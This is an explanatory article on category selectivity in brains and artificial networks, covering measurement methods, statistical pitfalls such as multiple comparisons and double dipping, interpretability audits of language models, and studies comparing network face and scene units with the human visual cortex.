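# Category-selective units in deep networks and in brains: where the analogy helps and where it misleads

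## Selective cells, selective brain regions and network units

Category selectivity is the tendency of a nerve cell, a brain region or a unit in an artificial neural network to respond more strongly to one category of input, such as faces, than to others. Neuroscientists have studied it since around 1970, first in single cells of monkeys and later in brain scans of people. Networks that learn to recognise images develop units with the same kind of preference, and researchers have since looked for counterparts in language models, the networks behind chatbots. The parallel has led to the suggestion that artificial networks capture something of how the brain handles categories. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) set out to test this idea in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. The value of the parallel depends first on what is being compared, because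 a nerve cell, a point in a brain scan and a number inside a network are very different things to measure.

### Cells and voxels

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To measure its selectivity, an experimenter places a fine electrode beside the cell, presents a series of stimuli and counts the spikes that follow each one. Suppose a cell fires 40 times a second when a monkey looks at faces, 12 times for houses and 10 times for fruit. The cell is selective for faces relative to houses and fruit, though it still fires for both. Its response to stimuli that were not presented remains unknown.

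Charles Gross and his colleagues at MIT reported the first category-selective cells around 1970. These were neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that fired selectively to hands or to faces. Researchers have since recorded cells selective for faces, hands and headless bodies in sheep and monkeys, as *Discriminable spatial patterns of activation for faces and bodies* describes.

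Most of the evidence from people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood flow and blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes, or voxels, and gives one reading for each. In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2008) found an average voxel size of 55 cubic millimetres across the 300 most-cited cognitive fMRI studies, and estimated that a voxel of this size holds 5.5 million neurons. That estimate looks too high, since the density he gives in the same review (20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre) implies 1.1 to 1.7 million. Even in finer scans, a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres holds roughly 16,000 to 24,000 cells, according to *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*.

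Pooling on this scale hides how the selectivity is spread among the cells. If the average firing rate of a voxel's 20,000 neurons rises by two spikes a second when a face appears, every cell might have added two spikes a second, or a tenth of the cells might have added twenty while the rest did not change. If half the cells prefer faces and the other half prefer houses to the same degree, the voxel shows no preference, although every cell in it is selective. fMRI can therefore detect selectivity only where many neighbouring neurons share it, and it does not support conclusions about single cells. *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain* makes this point about songbirds, and it holds for people too.

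In experiments on monkeys, Logothetis and his co-workers observed undiminished blood responses where there was no spiking. They concluded that the fMRI signal reflects an area's input and local processing more than its spiking output. Logothetis gives an example of how this can mislead. In monkeys, most cells in the visual area V5 respond to motion in a particular direction. Human fMRI studies seemed to find the same selectivity. After people had watched motion in one direction, which makes a still image appear to drift, V5 responded more strongly to the still image than it did after motion in both directions. But the apparent drift also attracts attention, which raises the fMRI signal. When experimenters added a second visual task to even out attention, the difference disappeared. Human V5 may well contain direction-selective cells, but those studies had not measured them.

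Electrode recordings are also biased toward large, active neurons. A substantial share of cortical cells may be silent during any given experiment, so a list of selective cells includes only those active enough to detect.

### Brain regions with a preferred category

A selective region is a cluster of voxels, at a recognisable place in the brain, that respond more to a target category than to a comparison set. Researchers usually divide the difference between the average responses by its uncertainty to get a t-value, and keep the voxels whose t-value is above some cut-off. Each region is defined by its own contrast, meaning a particular target category and comparison set.

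The fusiform face area (FFA), on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds more to faces than to objects. In *The Fusiform Face Area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) compared responses to faces and to assorted common objects, and found the FFA in 12 of the 15 people they scanned. The parahippocampal place area (PPA) responds more to scenes than to objects and faces (Bryan, Julian and Epstein, 2016, *Rectilinear Edge Selectivity Is Insufficient to Explain the Category Selectivity of the Parahippocampal Place Area*).

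The extrastriate body area (EBA) lies towards the side and back of the brain and responds to bodies without faces. It shows how much results depend on the comparison used. *From localization to distribution* found three clusters of voxels when it compared bodies with scrambled bodies, faces and objects together. When it compared bodies only with scrambled bodies, it found seven, and the cluster on the left side of the brain grew from about 2,500 to about 34,000 cubic millimetres.

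The visual word form area responds more to written words than to other kinds of image, but the contrast used to identify it can deliberately omit a category. *Visuospatial computations vary by category and stream and continue to develop in adolescence* compares words with every other category except numbers, so a voxel that responded just as strongly to digits would still count as word-selective.

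The language network is a set of mostly left-sided frontal and temporal areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of pronounceable non-words. Readers see letters and can sound them out in both cases, so subtracting the response to non-words leaves the response to word meaning and grammar. The network is far more spread out than the FFA, and it responds most to a kind of structure rather than a kind of object.

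None of these regions responds only to its preferred category. Several studies have found that scenes and other non-faces raise activity in the FFA above its resting level, though less than faces do. In *Decoding individual natural scene representations during perception and imagery*, researchers told individual scenes apart by the FFA activity they evoked, using pictures with no people or animals.

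### The grandmother cell

The best-known name for an extremely selective neuron, “grandmother cell”, began as a joke. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to a course that Jerry Lettvin taught at MIT around 1969. Lettvin told his students about a fictional neurosurgeon who found some 18,000 neurons that responded only to a mother, however she was shown. The surgeon removed them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards, Portnoy understood what a mother was but had no concept of his own mother. The surgeon then moved on to grandmother cells.

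The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already seriously proposed something similar. In 1967 he predicted "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, places and other complex stimuli, grouped into fields of the cortex, and he expected that destroying a field would abolish recognition of its category. Gross regards gnostic neurons and grandmother cells as virtually identical. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, objects that they are separate ideas and that blending them led neuroscientists to overlook other ways localised responses could arise. Barwich also points out that users of the term "grandmother cell" never settled whether such a cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general.

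Textbooks have mostly used the grandmother cell as a contrast to population coding, the view that the brain represents a thing by a pattern of activity across many cells, each of which also helps represent other things. Patterns can represent more things with the same number of cells. Ten on-off cells can represent ten things if each thing has its own cell, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. A pattern also degrades gradually when a cell dies. This second advantage is smaller than it looks, because the grandmother-cell idea never required that only one cell represent each thing, and the surgeon in Lettvin's story had to remove thousands.

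The recordings fit neither extreme neatly. Gross notes that even the most selective face cells usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of faces, and that they differ in which aspects of a face affect them. He concludes that a particular face probably corresponds to a specialised ensemble of cells. Horace Barlow had suggested in 1972 that a small number of "cardinal" cells might represent a percept that a single cell could not. The argument revived after researchers found concept cells in patients with epilepsy. These cells respond to a particular person or thing across different pictures, and *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* discusses them. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that grandmother cells are widespread in the brain, but acknowledges that other theorists strongly oppose this view. A cell can be strongly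 category-selective without being a grandmother cell, and the same is true of a unit in a network.

### What a unit is in a network

Recording from an artificial network is much easier than recording from a brain. Every intermediate result of the computation is a number that a researcher can read exactly, for any input, as often as needed. A unit is any one of these numbers that can be recorded and changed. The difficulty is choosing among the several kinds of unit.

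Many image networks are convolutional. Such a network contains filters, small grids of weights that it applies at every position of the image or of an earlier layer's output. At each position the network multiplies the local inputs by the weights, adds up the products and, in the common design known as ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero:

a(k, i, j) = max(0, b(k) + w(k) · x(i, j))

Here w(k) and b(k) are the weights and offset of filter k, and x(i, j) is the patch of input around position (i, j). The grid of results for one filter is a feature map, and each entry in the grid is a unit. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the last stage turns a standard-sized picture into 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions, or 100,352 units. The 49 units in a map share the same weights but cover different parts of the picture, so a face in the top left corner may activate one and leave another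 at zero. Averaging each map over its positions leaves 2,048 values to test instead of 100,352, and researchers may call either kind of value a unit or a neuron.

Language models are mostly transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each token separately. Inside the feed-forward block are the MLP neurons. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and in the simplest design, each one computes

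h(i) = f(w(i) · x + b(i))

and adds the vector h(i) v(i) to the residual stream. The input weights w(i) determine which pattern in the stream x activates the neuron, f is a simple non-linear function, and v(i) is what the neuron contributes when it is active. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total, while its residual stream has 768 coordinates.

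Some studies record those coordinates instead and also call them units. A coordinate of the residual stream has no input pattern or output vector of its own. Its value is the sum of what the token's initial encoding and all the earlier attention blocks and MLP neurons have added to it. If coordinate 300 is higher for sentences than for non-words, the difference may come from one MLP neuron or from thousands of small contributions. This makes a coordinate somewhat like a voxel, which also combines many signals, although a voxel's signals come from neighbouring cells.

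Both kinds of unit also produce one value per token. A sentence of twelve tokens gives twelve values, and the experimenter has to choose whether the unit's "response" is their average, the last one or something else.

Even within vision, studies define "face-selective" very differently. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, studied eight ResNet-50 networks trained on images without labels. They called a unit face-selective if it responded more to faces than to objects and more to faces than to scenes, with a p-value below 0.001 for each comparison. In the final layer they studied, 3.6% of units met this criterion. Dipani and Ratan Murty required a stronger response to faces than to each of five categories (bodies, scenes, objects, written characters and scrambled objects), with a t-value above 7, which in their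 data corresponds to a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻¹².

A unit that responds equally to faces and bodies can pass the first of these selections but not the other. Janini and Cichy checked on further images that their face units, taken together, responded more to faces than to bodies, but this average could hide individual units that did not. In the brain-imaging study of words and numbers above, "face-selective" describes a voxel with a t-value above 3, whereas in Gross's recordings it describes a single cell.

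### Three claims within one analogy

People who call network units analogous to selective cells or regions may be claiming any of three things.

The most modest claim, that the procedures of neuroscience can be applied to networks, is plainly true. Both of the 2026 studies got usable results in networks from the localizer, the standard test that finds a selective brain region by comparing responses to different categories of stimuli. The test supplies candidates for closer study, but we learn little about brains from its success in networks, because averages can be compared for any set of numbers that varies with the input.

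A more demanding claim is that the units and brain regions respond similarly. Sharing a preferred category is not enough to show this because, as Dipani and Ratan Murty stress, infinitely many response patterns satisfy the usual definition of face-selective. A unit that responds only to faces meets it, as does one that responds to nearly everything but slightly more to faces. The comparison has to cover the whole response profile, including how the unit or region ranks the things it does not prefer. The two studies disagree about how similar the responses are. Janini and Cichy conclude that the selective units of their networks largely reproduce the known preferences of the FFA and PPA, whereas Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that the form of selectivity in networks differs from the brain's. The studies used different images, networks and measures, so their conclusions conflict less than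 they seem to.

The strongest claim is that the units have the same function as their biological counterparts, and have it for the same reasons. Response measurements cannot settle this, however close the match. A cell may respond to faces because the brain uses it to recognise them, or because it receives signals from other cells that do so. Removing the cells is a better test, and in Lettvin's story the surgeon does this and then asks Portnoy about his mother. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) looks for similar evidence in the real literature, reports no known case of a patient who lost recognition of a single, highly familiar object, and counts this as evidence that grandmother cells have no causal role. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if such cells exist and are scattered among others, a stroke or an injury would hardly ever remove all the cells for one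 object and spare the rest. In a network, an experimenter can easily do the equivalent test by setting chosen units to zero and running the same input again.

Janini and Cichy describe two explanations for the selectivity of the FFA and PPA. In the first, evolution or experience has fitted these regions to particular tasks, such as identifying people and finding one's way. In the second, general-purpose visual learning produces preferences for faces and scenes without being aimed at those tasks. An experiment in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization* gives the second explanation some support. Networks learned to predict the activity of individual brain regions from training images that excluded each region's preferred category. The model neurons mostly preferred that category anyway. A preference for faces can therefore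 come from a filter for shapes that faces happen to share with other things, so two systems can both develop face-selective units even if they use them for different purposes.

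## Measuring selectivity and avoiding false positives

Any claim about what selective units do assumes that the units are selective. The usual method of finding them returns a list even when no units are selective, so the details of the search matter.

### The localizer step by step

The localizer has the same steps in a network as in a brain scan. The experimenter chooses a target set of stimuli that should engage the property of interest and a control set that resembles it in other respects. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) paired 240 twelve-word sentences with 240 strings of twelve non-words, so that length could not explain a difference. The experimenter records every unit as the model processes each stimulus, then reduces each unit's token-by-token values to a single response. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social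 & Mathematical Tasks in Language Models* (2025) describes averaging over all the tokens. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) kept only the value at the last token.

Next, the experimenter scores each unit by how much its responses to the two sets differ, ranks the units and applies a cut-off. The cut-off may be a fixed score or a fixed share, such as the top 1%. The experimenter then measures the chosen units on stimuli that were not used to select them.

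Small choices in the analysis change which units rank as most selective. To find units sensitive to grammar, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones. They ignored the sign of each activation, so a residual-stream coordinate that moved from −1 to −5 counted as responding more strongly. A ranking that kept the sign would have put the same coordinate near the bottom.

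### Four scores

The t-value, the usual score for finding selective brain regions, commonly takes the form known as Welch's t:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average responses to targets and controls, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of those responses, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. D-prime divides the same difference by the typical spread of the responses:

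d′ = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

With n stimuli in each set, t equals d′ × √(n/2). A unit with a d′ of 0.5 has a t-value of about 1.6 with 20 stimuli per set and about 5.5 with 240, although its preference is equally strong in both cases. With fewer images, a unit needs a larger d′ to reach a given cut-off in t, such as the value of 7 that Dipani and Ratan Murty used for face units.

The normalised difference index is simpler:

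index = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

One selectivity index divides the difference between two average responses by their sum. A cell that fires 40 times a second for faces and 11 times on average for other things scores 29/51, or 0.57, and so does a cell that fires 4 times and 1.1 times. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) applied the index to image networks, comparing each unit's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for all the others. The index runs from 0 to 1 there, but only because the activations cannot be negative. A residual-stream coordinate that averages 3 for sentences and −2 for non-words would score 5. The index also ignores the spread of the responses, so it cannot distinguish a consistent preference from one produced by a few extreme images.

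Average precision uses only the order of the responses. The experimenter ranks all stimuli from the strongest response to the weakest and, at each target, notes what share of the items so far are targets. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If three faces among ten pictures come first, second and fifth, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) scored MLP neurons this way on 60 personality-questionnaire items that covered five traits. For one analysis they took the top 1,000 neurons for each trait, so that count does not indicate how selective the neurons were.

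These scores can disagree badly about the same unit. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units in AlexNet, an early image network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Of the 60 images that most activated one unit, 59 were Monarch butterflies, and the unit's normalised difference index was 0.92. Either measure would suggest a butterfly detector, but 1,182 of the 1,241 butterflies in the test set fell outside the top 60, and 72 did not activate the unit at all.

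Gale and colleagues then set the threshold at the best trade-off between detecting Monarch butterflies and rejecting other images. More than 99% of the images above it showed something other than a Monarch. Monarchs made up fewer than one in 500 of the 721,536 images, so even a modest error rate on the rest produced far more false positives than correct detections. Selectivity measures disagreed for many other units too. In the network's last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a comparable share of one class among their top 60 images.

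### What pure noise looks like

Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 residual-stream coordinates each, or 131,072 units in total. Suppose none of them has a real preference for sentences over non-words. A network always gives the same output for the same input, so the noise comes from the choice of stimuli. By chance, a given unit will respond more strongly to sentences than to non-words in some samples but not in others.

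If none of 131,072 units is category-selective, a "top 1%" rule still selects about 1,311 of them, and a one-sided test at p = 0.05 selects about 6,554 by chance.

The best of these units can look impressive. With n stimuli per category, the d-prime of a noise unit varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(2/n). The largest of 131,072 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. This gives:

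- 20 stimuli per category: √(2/20) = 0.316, and 4.4 × 0.316 ≈ 1.4
- 240 stimuli per category: √(2/240) = 0.091, and 4.4 × 0.091 ≈ 0.4

With only 20 stimuli, the true figure is nearer 1.6 because the experimenter estimates the spread from the same few responses. The noise units in the top 1% would have an average d-prime of about 0.84, which would look convincing in a bar chart, but their average on new stimuli would be close to zero. Correlations between real units tend to lower the maximum and make the number of false positives vary more from sample to sample, but they do not change the expected number.

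*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* counted a monkey's cell as face-selective if its peak d-prime was at least 0.2. The same cut-off on the 131,072 units, with 240 stimuli per category, would count about 1,900 units as selective because of noise alone. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/131,072, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷. With this many stimuli, that corresponds to a d-prime of roughly 0.45.

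In a famous 2009 brain-imaging study, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that appeared to respond when they did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduced the effect in a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, using 300 film-review sentences. Several components of the model's activity correlated at p < 0.05 with whether a review was positive or negative. Correcting for the number of tests removes this result.

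### Selecting and testing on the same data

Correcting for the number of tests guards against choosing units that have no preference, but selection can still exaggerate the preferences of the units that remain. This happens when researchers use the same data to choose voxels or cells and then to measure them, a mistake that Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They examined 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them, or 42%. They did not think that all 57 papers were wrong, since the main claim might not depend on the distorted result and many of the distortions might be small.

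Their first demonstration used real brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select the voxels that distinguished any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy. When they replaced the brain data with random numbers, the classifier did just as well.

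The data were split into odd and even runs too late, after the even runs had already been used in choosing the voxels. When the voxels were chosen using separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant, so the circular analysis had exaggerated a real effect. Accuracy for the task fell to chance, which showed that the apparent task effect was a product of the circular analysis.

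A second demonstration shows that a strict cut-off does not solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the selected voxels. The difference was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, when about five would be expected by chance. Voxels at the edge of the region had passed the cut-off partly because noise had raised their response to A.

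Selecting voxels with a contrast that looks unrelated to the test can still bias the result. Suppose an experimenter selects voxels by their summed response to A and B, then tests the difference, but has more data for A. The average for B is noisier, so selection favours voxels whose B average is high by chance, and B appears stronger than it is. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend using separate data unless the researcher can show that the selection and the test are independent. A researcher who splits the data several times has to select voxels afresh for each split.

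### Safeguards that carry over to networks

Researchers who scan the language network now commonly split the data by run. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* describes using one run to define a region and the other to measure its response, then swapping the two runs. *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI* describes using three of four runs to select the top 10% of voxels and the fourth to measure their response.

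In a network, this kind of split must use different stimuli in each half. A second run with the same sentences would produce the same activations, so the two halves would agree perfectly even if the units had been selected by chance. For the same reason, d-prime in a network has to use the spread across stimuli. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* defines it this way for monkey cells, after averaging repeated presentations, whereas *Network dynamics of human face perception* uses the spread across trials.

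The shuffling test used on brain recordings also works on networks without any change. For the human recordings in *Network dynamics of human face perception*, researchers randomly reassigned the category labels 10,000 times and recomputed d-prime each time, to see how often chance alone would match the real value. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a similar check on seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they split 1,000 sentence pairs in half and used each half separately to select the top 1% of residual-stream coordinates. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their coordinates, depending on the phenomenon. When the researchers attached random labels to grammatical sentences only, the overlap was 1.03%, about what chance predicts, so the original selection was clearly responding to something systematic in the sentences.

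Different stimuli from the same source can share the same quirk. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron whose most activating sentences in one dataset seemed to be about song titles. Its most activating sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles. Testing the neuron on a held-out half of the first dataset would have confirmed the wrong label. Kryvosheieva and colleagues faced a related risk because a program had generated their sentences. They repeated the search on other collections that covered some of the same phenomena and again found significant overlap.

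Ablating the selected 1% of units by setting them to zero lowered accuracy on held-out sentence pairs by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for a random 1%. The average effect ranged from 0.76% to 20.91% across models. Phenomena with more consistent units did not show larger effects, so a unit can be reliably selective without mattering much to performance.

Random units are an imperfect control. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that a localizer may pick out units with unusually large activations, and that setting these to zero can disrupt a model whatever they represent. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced activations with their average instead of zero, the localized units still had a larger effect than random ones, which makes this explanation less likely for their units. Comparing localized units with random units matched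 for activation size would test the explanation more directly.

In a network, unlike a brain, researchers can also repeat the whole analysis on a copy with random weights. This control is more demanding than a shuffle, because units with random weights can still differ in how they respond to different stimuli. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that 2.5% of neurons in an untrained model passed a test for preferring Tamil script, compared with 14% in trained models of the same family.

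### An audit of 17 language models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) applied several of these safeguards to reported parallels between language models and brains in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* They tested 17 openly available models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). They chose neurons and settings on one set of data, scored them on another, and compared the results with those from shuffled labels or made-up concepts.

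One study began with MLP neurons that seemed to respond to a single concept, such as Paris. In a representative model, the best neurons had a d-prime of about 6 on the stimuli used to select them but about 2 on held-out stimuli, so roughly two-thirds of their apparent selectivity came from the selection process. Several real concepts scored lower than made-up ones.

The most selective neuron's response indicated its concept, but activating that neuron alone also failed to produce the concept. When Wu and colleagues clamped the neuron (held its activation at a chosen value), the text deteriorated without turning to the concept. Adding a pattern across the whole residual stream worked much better. With a "Paris" pattern, a story about a woman drinking her morning coffee gained a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. The clamping failure does not prove that the neuron plays no part, since clamping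 may push it outside its normal range.

Adding such a pattern is called steering, and here the strength of the intervention caused trouble. With a fixed strength in raw units, steering seemed to become more effective as models grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. But the residual stream has a different typical length in each model, so the same procedure changed it by anything from 12% to 27%, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues instead used

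h′ = h + c‖h‖d

where h is the residual stream, ‖h‖ its length, d a pattern scaled to length 1, and c the chosen fraction. They selected the layer and the value of c on some concepts and tested them on others. Steering then worked at every size, with no significant trend. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of size, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase remains possible.

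The results for numbers depended on the rule for choosing neurons. Number neurons in animals have bell-shaped tuning, meaning each responds most to a preferred number and less to numbers on either side. Wu and colleagues gave the models the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40. All 17 models had neurons that tracked the number closely on held-out values. When the researchers ranked neurons by their correlation with n, they found only neurons whose response rose or fell steadily. The ranking guaranteed this, because a neuron that peaks near 20 and falls away on both sides has a correlation with n close to zero.

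A second ranking sorted neurons by how well a curve fitted their responses. Bell-shaped neurons now appeared in every model and made up as much as 43% of the top 30, though in several models, most of them from the Qwen family, none reached the top 30. Many of these neurons kept similar tuning when the number was written as a word instead of a digit. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation between the two tuning curves averaged 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The first ranking would have suggested that language models lack the kind of number neuron found in animals, while the second would have suggested that many have it.

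One parallel held up in every model. A linear formula could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activity that the city's name produced, but not when the labels were shuffled. Wu and colleagues point out that this test uses the whole population of units, so the choice of individual neurons can't bias it.

The results for language were less straightforward. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affected predictions in Chinese or English, a measure called attribution. They set the top-ranked neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out text. Removing Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing English-selective neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

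Part of this asymmetry may arise because almost any damage hurts Chinese text more than English. In that case, Chinese-selective neurons would look specific and English-selective ones would not, even if the two sets were equally specialised. Adding the two differences cancels out this general weakness, and the sum was significantly positive in every model. This supports some specialisation by language, but does not show that Chinese is more separate than English.

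The results also depended on how neurons were ranked. In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how much more active they were in one language than in the other. Chinese-selective and English-selective ablation were then each specific in seven models. Wu and colleagues describe the asymmetry as reversed, though the equal counts suggest it disappeared.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reached almost the opposite result with a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model the audit also covers. The study compared seven languages and three selection rules. Two of the rules were based on how often a neuron's activation was positive, and ablating the "English" neurons selected this way had no measurable effect on English. The third rule used the full range of activations, including negative values, and ablating its English neurons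 clearly harmed English. Under all three rules, ablating the neurons assigned to Chinese alone had little effect on Chinese. Under the third rule, 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were assigned to a group of languages, most often Chinese and Japanese. The audit compared Chinese only with English, so a neuron that responds equally to Chinese and Japanese could pass its test as Chinese-selective.

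## Face and scene units compared with the human visual cortex

Researchers test whether selective units share a brain region's whole response profile by showing the same pictures to networks and to people in a scanner. The two 2026 studies that disagree on the answer used very different pictures.

### Forty kinds of picture

Janini and Cichy scanned 32 people for comparison with their eight ResNet-50 networks. The networks were self-supervised. In training, each one received altered copies of photographs (cropped, flipped or recoloured) and learned to produce similar representations for copies of the same photograph and different representations for different photographs. No part of the networks' design was specific to faces or scenes.

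The researchers used the same localizer images to find face and scene units in the networks and to locate the FFA and PPA in each person. They then presented 5,152 images in 40 conditions, among them round objects, cartoon faces and empty rooms. For each condition, they averaged the responses across the images and across the voxels in a region or the selected units in a network. This gave each region and each set of units a profile of 40 numbers.

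Averaged over the eight networks, the response profile of the face units correlated 0.73 with that of the FFA, and that of the scene units correlated 0.93 with that of the PPA. The selection method guarantees some of this agreement, because it picks face units that respond strongly to faces. With the preferred category excluded, the correlations fell to 0.59 and 0.83, so the order of the units' responses to the other categories is also roughly similar to the brain's. Measurement noise explains almost none of the gap between the face correlation and 1, since the human profiles had reliabilities of 0.985 and 0.992.

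The FFA responded more to round textures and objects than to angular ones, and the PPA did the reverse. In all eight networks, the face units shared the FFA's preference and the scene units shared the PPA's. The FFA and the face units also responded more to animals than to objects, while the PPA and the scene units responded more to large objects, such as a copier or a ladder, than to small objects or animals. These preferences remained when Janini and Cichy replaced the pictures with "texforms", distorted versions that keep much of the original texture but that viewers cannot identify, so they must depend partly on visual features that can be detected without recognising what is pictured.

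Scene units and the PPA also responded similarly to space. Both responded more to desks and counters than to single objects, and most to places a person could walk into. The networks' face units, like the FFA, responded more to animal faces than to objects, and more to objects in which people see an illusory face than to similar objects without one.

Other effects were consistent in people but not in networks:

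| Effect in the human region | Networks that agreed | Networks that showed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| FFA: cartoon faces above objects | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| FFA: eyes alone above objects | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| PPA: empty rooms above several pieces of furniture | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| FFA: category matters more than picture size | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| PPA: category matters more than picture size | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

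The remaining networks showed no significant difference. For the size test, Janini and Cichy shrank pictures to a third of their width and height and surrounded them with grey. The units kept their preferred category at both sizes, but in many networks shrinking a picture changed the response at least as much as changing its category did.

All eight networks had the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, but they differed in whether they preferred eyes and whether they preferred furniture. Small differences in training method can evidently reverse these preferences, so a result from one self-supervised network is weak evidence about self-supervised learning in general.

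Janini and Cichy suggest that the furniture result comes from the training photographs. They inspected 1,000 images from ImageNet, the networks' training set, and found a navigable scene in about a third of them but an empty room in only 0.2%. Infants, by contrast, see many bare walls, doors and ceilings. The effect of picture size is harder to attribute to training, because the networks were trained on crops as small as 8% of an image. The grey surround may have affected the units because the networks lack the brain's ability to separate an object from its background.

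### 515 photographs, one at a time

Dipani and Ratan Murty used everyday photographs and did not sort them into conditions. Their brain data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people viewed thousands of photographs in a high-resolution scanner. All eight saw the same 515 photographs three times each. Dipani and Ratan Murty showed these 515 to 35 trained networks of many designs and compared the networks' responses with the brain responses, photograph by photograph.

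The researchers compared a network's selective units with a brain region in two ways. The first used the average response of the units, or of the region's voxels, to each photograph. The second used the pattern of activity across units or voxels. For each of the 132,355 possible pairs of the 515 photographs, the researchers calculated the distance between the two patterns. They then correlated the network's distances with the brain region's to test whether photographs that evoked similar patterns in one also did so in the other. The benchmark was the agreement between one person's brain and another's.

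*Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that no network correlated with people as strongly as people correlated with one another. For average responses, the median correlation over nine brain regions was 0.71 between people and 0.56 between networks and people. For response patterns, the medians were 0.47 and 0.21.

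These figures appear to be uncorrected for noise, in which case they flatter the networks. A comparison between two people contains scanner noise on both sides, while a comparison between a person and a network contains it only on the person's side. The standard correction is

corrected r = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

where r₁₂ is the measured correlation between two systems, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the reliabilities of each system's own responses. A network's reliability is 1. Suppose a brain region's is 0.72. Two people with identical underlying responses would then correlate at only 0.72, but a network that matched them perfectly would correlate at √0.72, or 0.85. On that assumption, the 0.71 between people becomes 0.99 and the 0.56 for networks becomes 0.66, so a gap of 0.15 grows to about 0.33.

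The full study, a preprint by Dipani and Ratan Murty, does apply the correction and finds gaps of about this size. Median agreement between people was 0.98 for the FFA, 0.99 for the EBA and 1.01 for the PPA (a corrected value can slightly exceed 1). The network that matched people best overall fell short by 0.32, 0.25 and 0.31, respectively. For patterns, it fell short by 0.43, 0.62 and 0.75.

The researchers also found that face units in networks resembled the FFA less than one person's FFA resembled another person's EBA, a body-selective region. This is probably a harder test for the networks than it sounds, because everyday photographs tend to show faces and bodies together, which would make the two regions respond more alike than they would to isolated faces and headless bodies.

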